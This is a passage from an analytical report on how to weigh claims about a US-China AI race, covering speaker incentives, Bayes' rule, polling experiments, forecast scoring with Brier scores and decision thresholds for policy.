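The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that donors linked to Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. Only about a tenth of that, $611 million, went to candidates, AI safety organisations and groups that don't disclose their donors. Pixel Envy points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with an institute to which Trump gave $1 million. The New York Post publicised the report and quoted the head of Build American AI, but did not say who funds his group.

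Several critics of the race also rely on the same researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Amadori and colleagues quote his observation that many of its promoters benefit through investments or looser rules. Abiri cites him too, and Transformer based much of its article on a paper he co-wrote. If the same conclusion appears in all four places, it therefore counts as roughly one opinion.

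He and Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", also found critics who say the idea serves technology firms and defence contractors. But they trace the idea largely to officials and policy experts who see AI as vital to national security. Company lobbying may therefore have amplified a belief that many people in Washington would have held anyway.

Abiri's criticism of American policy is better judged by his argument than by the fact that he teaches law at Peking University. Abiri writes that dropping safety rules to win the race makes sense only if a lead would last, the rules slow companies down, and greater speed makes the country safer overall.

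Abiri's evidence is uneven. He says the American lead fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, but those percentages compare Arena scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. He also argues that good rules can help innovation, though he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules, a weak guide to the cost of testing AI models. The record of Chinese models catching up within months is stronger evidence for his case. If that continues, a company that skips safety tests will gain little lasting advantage.

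Supporters of the industry sometimes accuse their critics of helping China. In September 2026 witnesses told a congressional panel that China was using bot networks, state media and groups inside the United States to stir up opposition to American AI infrastructure, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). Some investors go further and claim that China pays local activists to oppose data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found a lack of evidence for this, though it did not rule out Chinese influence on the wider debate. Proof that China runs bot networks would not show that it pays activists. Residents may also have good reasons to oppose a data centre, whether or not Chinese bots promote the same view.

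### Claims made in China and Europe

Chinese state media gain from making Chinese AI look both successful and harmless. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) used Wired's story about influencers paid to repeat warnings about Chinese AI to argue that Americans exaggerate the threat. The publisher's motive doesn't undermine the facts, since an American reporter had found them, but the payments don't show that the warnings were wrong. Four months later another state newspaper, China Daily, reported that Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones.

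Some claims that China is behind come from China itself. Alibaba's chairman said in 2024 that Chinese firms were possibly two years behind the leading American ones. Companies usually want to look strong to investors, so this is more informative than a boast. But Alibaba could also gain from saying it, because a company short of chips benefits if Beijing subsidises them or Washington relaxes its export controls. The Chinese government also implied a weakness when it promised a special push on chips in its 2026 five-year plan.

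European officials worry about both countries. Abiri notes that in April 2025 the European Commission said it wanted the European Union to become a global leader in AI and stressed the need to be more competitive. That implies Europe isn't leading now, but gives no measure of the gap. Two months earlier, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned about authoritarian governments in the same speech. His advice may have been right for Europe, but American companies that sell AI there would also gain from lighter European rules.

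### How much an interested claim proves

A claim isn't false because the speaker profits from it. But it carries little information if the speaker would have made it either way. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much a listener should learn. If T means that the statement is true and C means that the speaker claims it is, then

P(T given C) = P(T) × P(C if true) / [P(T) × P(C if true) + P(not T) × P(C if false)]

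Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that China will have the best AI model within a year. An executive who wants a government contract then says that it will. The listener believes the executive would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. The new estimate is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%

Now suppose a cautious analyst makes the same claim. The analyst would make it with probability 0.5 if it were true, but only 0.05 if it were false:

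(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 ≈ 81%

The analyst often stays silent when the claim is true, but the analyst's warning is much more persuasive because the analyst rarely warns when the claim is false. A warning's strength as evidence depends on the probability of hearing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. That ratio is about 1.1 for the executive and 10 for the analyst. The executive's silence would be more informative than the executive's warning. If the executive, who nearly always warns about China, had the chance to do so and didn't, the listener's estimate that the claim is true should fall from 30% to about 18%.

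Hearing the same claim from several executives adds less evidence than it seems to. Five such executives who had reached their views independently would raise the estimate to about 44%, but if all five were repeating the same report, it should stay near 33%.

Undisclosed payments do harm because they lead people to use the wrong numbers. A viewer who mistakes a paid influencer for an independent observer might arrive at 81% when the right figure would be 33%. Wang's advertisement had his name on it, so readers could take his interest into account.

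These probabilities are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, but a speaker's record helps. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Technology companies have used the same argument against regulation ever since, although the evidence about Chinese AI has changed a great deal. This suggests that they would make the argument whether or not it was true. Sam Altman's unsupported claim in 2017 about a Chinese crash programme is a reason to ask for evidence when he makes similar claims.

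Statements that hurt the speaker's own case deserve more weight. If Nvidia admitted that export controls were holding Chinese labs back, that would be more informative than Anthropic saying so again.

Listeners can discount speakers with a stake in the claim too heavily. Nearly everyone who knows a frontier lab from the inside has a stake in the industry, so ignoring them all would mean relying on people who know less. The discount also applies only to claims made without evidence. If a company publishes test results that others can repeat, listeners can judge the results directly, and the company's motive matters mainly as a reason to ask what it left out.

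### What race talk does to public opinion

Many Americans think China is ahead. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Seth and Quaggin report that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% saw the two as level and 33% were unsure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a London consultancy (not the American group that Anthropic funded). In 11 of the countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead. Most model tests and chip counts put the United States ahead, but the polls can't show whether people's views come from advertising, news about Chinese models or something else.

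Americans tend to want both a lead and stricter rules, so poll results depend heavily on whether people have to choose. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10. RAND did not ask what they would give up for it, but the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about that trade-off in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

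Polls need extra care when they appear at a convenient moment or have an interested sponsor. *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (Issues & Insights, 2025) reported, soon after DeepSeek's R1 was released, that most Americans feared losing the lead to China and supported more government investment. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) described a poll paid for by a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear that AI threatens their work.

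To learn whether race talk changes minds, researchers have to show different messages to people chosen at random. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment of this kind with 2,000 Americans in 2018. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. One group read nothing more, and the other three each read a short news article:

| Article | Person quoted |
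|---|---|
| America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

All respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that might worsen the arms race, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Only the article quoting Musk made much difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The article urging Americans to stay ahead had little effect.

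The experiment doesn't show that race talk is harmless or useless. Even the comparison group had read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not show what happens when people hear about a race for the first time. It also tested only one short article, years before ChatGPT, and its questions covered military spending but not domestic regulation.

In a newer survey, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) questioned almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal laws that would stop states regulating AI. They showed people a quotation from Sacks, without naming him, about cutting red tape to help American companies win, and 35% agreed while 21% disagreed. They also randomly varied the party and AI policy of an imaginary candidate. Candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children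 gained support. But the survey didn't compare the same policy with and without a warning about China, so it can't show how much such a warning changes support for regulation.

An experiment on Chinese threats in general offers some evidence that such warnings work. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports that Democrats' and Republicans' foreign policy preferences moved in the same direction, whoever delivered the message. If people respond the same way to claims about AI, they may not discount speakers who stand to gain as much as they should under Bayes' rule.

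Race talk may affect people in China as well. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised online experiment in which reminding Chinese internet users of their country's technological conflict with the United States made them more willing to share personal data. A Chinese company that wanted more data would therefore also have a reason to talk about the race.

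## A procedure for testing a race claim

Knowing what a speaker stands to gain helps a listener decide how far to trust a race claim, but somebody still has to check the claim itself. These steps work for most claims, including claims of a safe lead:

1. Restate the claim as a quantity, a threshold and a date.
2. Say what people would observe if the claim were false.
3. Choose the measure before seeing the results.
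4. Find out who produced the data.
5. Compare rival explanations of the same evidence.
6. State the answer as a range.
7. Score the claim when the date comes.

Defence planners and intelligence agencies have used versions of most of these steps for decades. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall ran from 1973 to 2015, practised *net assessment*, or working out how two rivals would fare against each other in a particular contest. Its analysts listed each side's weapons, then asked what each side was short of, how the balance was shifting, and how one side would respond to the other. The approach helps with restating a claim because an analyst has to decide what the contest is before choosing a quantity to measure.

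The method for comparing explanations comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who described the *analysis of competing hypotheses* in a 1999 book. An analyst makes a table of every plausible hypothesis and every important piece of evidence, then marks which evidence fits which hypothesis. Even striking evidence doesn't help the analyst choose if it fits every hypothesis. Heuer advised favouring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, since people who look for support can usually find some. A biased analyst can still produce a biased table, but a critic can point to the entry that looks wrong.

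Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, assigns probability ranges to terms such as "very unlikely" (5% to 20%) and "likely" (55% to 80%). The need for this became clear in 1951, when a National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility" and the analysts who wrote it turned out to have meant anything from 20% to 80%. The directive also separates probability from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

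News reports about AI often give a single figure where a range would be more accurate. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate for June 2026 by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. The firm's estimate for May was 9%, and the average over the previous year was 10% to 15%. A gap that shrinks by a third in a month probably reflects one or two model releases, so "6% to 15% over the past year" would be more informative. China Daily gave a figure of 3% in October, but that would show the gap had halved only if both figures came from the same index. A headline figure can also be just one end of a range. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible Chinese lag at "up to nine months", which could also mean two months.

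### "China is going to win the AI race"

Jensen Huang's remark of 5 November 2025 is a good test case because it left out nearly everything the procedure needs. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), he had told a conference in Washington a week earlier that "we are well ahead today". On the evening of his remark, he said China was "nanoseconds behind". Chinese AI can't have improved that much in a week, so Huang was either using different measures or speaking loosely.

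His clarification is the easier of the two to test, because it describes the present. If "nanoseconds" means less than a month, the clarification was wrong about the best models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and always by at least four.

Testing the forecast requires a definition of winning, which Huang did not give. In April 2025 he had called AI a "long-term, infinite race", which nobody could win. At the Washington conference he wanted the United States to win 80% of the global AI market, but missing that target would not mean that China had won. If American companies held 75%, for example, China would have at most 25%.

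Another possible measure is the number of strong labs. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. If the measure is how many labs have a model within six months of the frontier, China could win without ever having the best model.

Most people who heard Huang probably took him to mean that China would have the best AI, so a reasonable restatement is that by 31 December 2028, a Chinese model will have had the highest ECI score for three months in a row. The three-month requirement excludes a brief lead between two American releases. Huang gave no date, so the listener has to choose one, because without a date the forecast could never be proved wrong.

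If the restated claim is false, no Chinese model will have held the top score for that long by the end of 2028. The lag between the two countries' trend lines was about six months in July 2026, so if China is on course to pass the United States in 2028, the lag should already be well under three months by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI produces the index, and it belongs to neither government. But the index includes FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI paid for, and OpenAI had access to most of its problems. Kimi K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, so a careful tester would also calculate the scores without it. Huang has called China a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia, but his interests matter less once the test relies on someone else's data.

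Huang's main reasons were cheap energy and light regulation. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, found some support for the energy argument. Microsoft had chips "sitting in inventory" because it couldn't find enough power for them. A net assessment compares the inputs each side lacks. American companies sometimes lack electricity, while Chinese ones mostly lack chips. Energy would decide the contest in China's favor only if the American power shortage became worse than the Chinese chip shortage.

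*Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) mentions another of Huang's arguments, that banning sales of the best chips to China may push it to make its own. Chinese chip production should eventually show whether he is right.

With three hypotheses about the end of 2028, Heuer's table might look like this:

| Evidence | China overtakes | China stays less than a year behind | China falls further behind |
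|---|---|---|---|
| Huang predicts a Chinese win | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| China has plenty of electricity | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Kimi K3 ranks third on one index in July 2026 | Fits | Fits | Counts against |
| Kimi K3 is on the existing Chinese trend on the ECI | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| The United States has most of the chips and restricts renting them | Counts against | Fits | Fits |

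Huang's prediction and his argument about electricity fit every hypothesis, so they are almost no help in choosing between them. The middle hypothesis has the least evidence against it. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives an interim result that also fits this hypothesis. It describes the frontier 11 months after Huang spoke as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

A reasonable estimate for the restated forecast is 5% to 20%, which the American standards call "very unlikely". Confidence in that estimate should be low, because AI's growing role in AI research could break the trends. Somebody who expects Chinese chips to improve quickly could defend a higher figure.

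### What Eric Schmidt predicted in 2017

In November 2017, Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* attributed a forecast to the chairman of Google's parent company. People still quote the forecast, usually saying that China would catch up with the US by 2020 and be better by 2025.

The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that Schmidt was summarising China's national AI plan. After listing the dates, he told the audience that the Chinese government had said this. His summary overstated the plan, which said only that *some* Chinese AI technologies and applications would be world-leading by 2025. CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) repeated the stronger version a month later, and the claim came to be treated as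 Schmidt's own prediction.

Schmidt made his own forecast at the same event, when an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years. He gave no probability, but said he assumed the American lead would continue, that the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly", and that it was hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

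| Statement | Whose it was | Result, judged by the best models |
|---|---|---|
| China catches up by 2020 | China's plan, in Schmidt's summary | Wrong |
| China is better by 2025 | China's plan, in Schmidt's summary | Wrong |
| The American lead lasts until late 2022 | Schmidt | Right |
| The two are about level by late 2022, "possibly" | Schmidt | Too vague to score |

In mid-2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, and no Chinese lab announced a language model of similar size until the following year. That September, Fortune (2020) quoted Schmidt warning that without action, Americans would ask "in 10 or 20 years" how they had missed it. This suggests he did not think China had already caught up.

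The result for 2025 was closer. According to AI News, Stanford HAI found that American and Chinese models had traded the top position several times since early 2025. But Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes American models in a chart caption as leading "throughout" on Arena. Even the AI News account, which is more favourable to China, puts the two countries at about the same level rather than China ahead. On Arena, China had very nearly caught up by February 2025, about five years after the first date in the headline forecast.

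The verdict depends on the measure used. China's own count of computing power, published in 2021, put China far ahead of the United States. Because nobody had agreed on a measure in 2017, supporters and critics of the 2020 forecast could each cite a real figure to support their view.

Even an agreed measure can be applied inconsistently. Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake American ones on "a major leaderboard". Before the prediction was graded, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explained that the result had to cover broad capability and that a win on "a narrow subtask" would not be enough. In October 2026, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 had come first on Arena's ranking for building web pages. The original wording allows that reading, but the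 published explanation rules it out. The grade matters because only two of the ten predictions for that year were graded as hits.

### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

Hits and misses are a crude way to grade forecasters, because someone who was 51% sure gets the same mark as someone who was 99% sure. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes the probability into account:

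Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that in 2017 one person believed the headline about Schmidt and another doubted it, and that both put probabilities on three of the statements:

| Statement | Outcome | Believer | (p − o)² | Doubter | (p − o)² |
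|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China catches up by 2020 | No | 70% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| China is better by 2025 | No | 80% | 0.64 | 10% | 0.01 |
| The American lead lasts until late 2022 | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.54 | | 0.05 |

The believer would have done better by answering 50% every time. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it also means that forecasters score best on average by reporting what they really think. Three forecasts are too few to show who has better judgment, especially because one mistaken belief about China would spoil all three.

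The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That openness is unusual and useful, but the predictions come without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and a hit rate of 48% could be excellent for bold predictions or poor for safe ones.

### Forecasts that are still open

Several forecasts about China and the United States now have dates, and most come from scaling01's July 2026 trend lines. One target in the table is an ECI score of 161, the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

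| Forecast | When it falls due | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI reaches an ECI score of 161 | 23 December 2026 (7 November to 22 February) | scaling01 |
| Moonshot passes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index | February 2027 | scaling01 |
| The general Chinese trend reaches an ECI score of 161 | 7 March 2027 (28 December to 18 June) | scaling01 |
| Chinese models pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index | Late 2027 | scaling01 |
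| Chinese models pass American ones on the ECI | Never, on these trends | scaling01 |
| A Chinese company overtakes the American leaders (chance below 20%) | 2029 to 2031 | Justin Lin, then at Alibaba |
| China dominates the AI industries | 2030 | China's plan, in Schmidt's summary |

The ranges in brackets are too narrow because they allow for uncertainty about where the trend line runs, but not for the chance that the trend breaks.

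The growth rates from scaling01 make a forecast of "never" testable within a year. Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while Moonshot was gaining about 14. If those rates continue, the gap between the two labs will grow by four to 11 points a year, so a shrinking gap would count against the forecast.

In the main text, scaling01 forecasts a Chinese lead in late 2027, but a closing note gives the date as early 2027. Anyone who plans to score the forecast should choose one date now, and should also decide which version of the index to use if Artificial Analysis changes the tests.

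The forecast also applies only "if dynamics stay the same", and they may change. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) described how American limits on renting chips could slow Moonshot. If that happens and no crossover follows, scaling01's supporters could say that the forecast never applied. They should say now which changes would cancel it.

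scaling01 lists several possible reasons for the steep Chinese trend on the Artificial Analysis index. Following is easier than leading, labs can practise for well-known tests, and distillation helps. The two fastest Chinese labs may also have been lucky. Followers and copiers should slow down as they approach the leader, because they have less left to learn from it. A clear Chinese lead on the index would therefore be strong evidence that something else was driving the progress.

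Lin's forecast is one of the few that give a probability. He was leading the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models when he spoke at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes. Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* reports that Lin put the chance of a Chinese firm overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, and called even 20% "very optimistic".

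Other reports describe a different event. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Lin estimated the chance that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs". In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, the panel was asked whether the world's leading AI company would be Chinese. A Chinese company that led in customers in 2030 without such a breakthrough would satisfy Geopolitechs' version but not Bloomberg's.

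The same thing happened to a remark by Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI. Geopolitechs quotes him as saying that the gap "may not have narrowed", while The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports a warning that it might be widening. A Chinese account published a transcript of the event, so anyone scoring these forecasts can start from the original words. The panel was also divided, with Yao Shunyu of Tencent very optimistic about a Chinese company taking the lead.

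### Claims based on secret evidence

Officials sometimes say that critics would agree with them about a race claim if the critics could see the classified evidence. This may be true, as it was for President Eisenhower during the missile gap debate. But Nicolas Chaillan and Raj Iyer had both worked at the Pentagon, and they disagreed completely about who led in military AI.

Without exposing a source, outsiders can reasonably ask for the claim to be stated as a quantity and a date, with a probability and a level of confidence. They can also ask what kind of evidence supports it, since a photograph of a building is different from an inference about what somebody intends to build. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives, so this work should already exist.

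People testing a race claim can also ask who disagrees with it. During the missile gap, the low estimates from the Army and Navy were the most useful part of the official forecast. A review by people with different interests, such as an allied government or members of Congress from both parties, would add some assurance. It would add less if someone picked the reviewers for their views, as happened with Team B.

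An agency that can't publish a forecast can still make itself accountable for it by running the text through a *hash function*, which turns any document into a short string of characters, and publishing only the string. Nobody can work back from the string to a long document, but changing a single letter would produce a different string. When the agency releases the forecast years later, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the strings match. This works only if the agency commits to releasing every forecast, including the embarrassing ones.

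Some claims based on private evidence can also be checked against public records. Outsiders can't see the logs behind Anthropic's accusation that Chinese labs copied its models. But AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models. The review is good independent evidence that the practice exists, but not of how much it helps.

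If an official won't give even a quantity or a date, listeners have only the official's word. They should treat it like any other statement from someone with a stake in the matter, but give it some extra weight because the official has access to better information.

### When weak evidence is enough

A government may have to act before it can test a claim properly. Michael Kuiken used this argument to defend the proposed American AGI programme. It is a good argument when acting takes few resources and falling behind would do great harm.

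Let p be the probability that the country will fall behind unless it acts. If it acts and the danger was not real, it pays the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing and the danger was real, it pays the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that acting would have prevented. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

which is the same as

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

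The table applies this to two policies, with invented costs in arbitrary units:

| Policy | False alarm | Miss | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard AI labs better against spies | 1 | 24 | 4% |
| Start a crash programme to build AGI first | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| The same programme, if losing would be ten times as bad | 60 | 400 | 13% |
| The same programme, if a needless race would also be ten times as bad | 600 | 400 | 60% |

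If the probability of falling behind is between 5% and 20%, as estimated for Huang's claim, guarding the labs is worthwhile throughout that range, so a government could reasonably do it without believing Huang. The crash programme is not worthwhile anywhere in the range under the original estimate of how bad losing would be. If losing would be ten times as bad, the programme is worthwhile at 20% but not at 5%, so a better estimate of the probability becomes valuable.

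The last row shows the main objection to arguments that the stakes are too high to wait. If AI is powerful enough that losing the race would be a catastrophe, a needless race to build it could be one too. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so raising both by the same factor doesn't change the decision.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, assess the risks of a national race. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI. They rate an American government project to build advanced AI first as high-risk for losing control of the AI, for war between great powers, and for locking in bad values or a permanent authoritarian government. But they also rate today's approach, in which companies build AI with little regulation, as high-risk for loss of control. By their ratings, a national project therefore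 mainly adds risks of war and lock-in, partly offset by a lower risk of misuse. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and people who think AI is easier to control would consider a false alarm much less harmful.

Some policies proposed in response to a race claim are worth adopting even if the claim is false. Schmidt made this point in 2017 with the American interstate highways, which the government justified partly on military grounds. He said the country benefited enormously from them whether or not it needed them to move missiles. He was arguing for more basic research and for letting in talented foreign scientists, which would probably be worthwhile whatever China did. Adopting such policies because of a false alarm would do almost no harm and might even do good. They can therefore be justified with hardly any evidence about China and without a race claim.

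The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, which a government often has. If a Chinese lab will release its next model in three months, a government that can wait until then will have better evidence. Waiting makes most sense for steps that are hard to undo, such as a crash programme that a rival would notice and copy. Lab security is the worst thing to delay, because nobody can take back a model's parameters once a spy has copied them.
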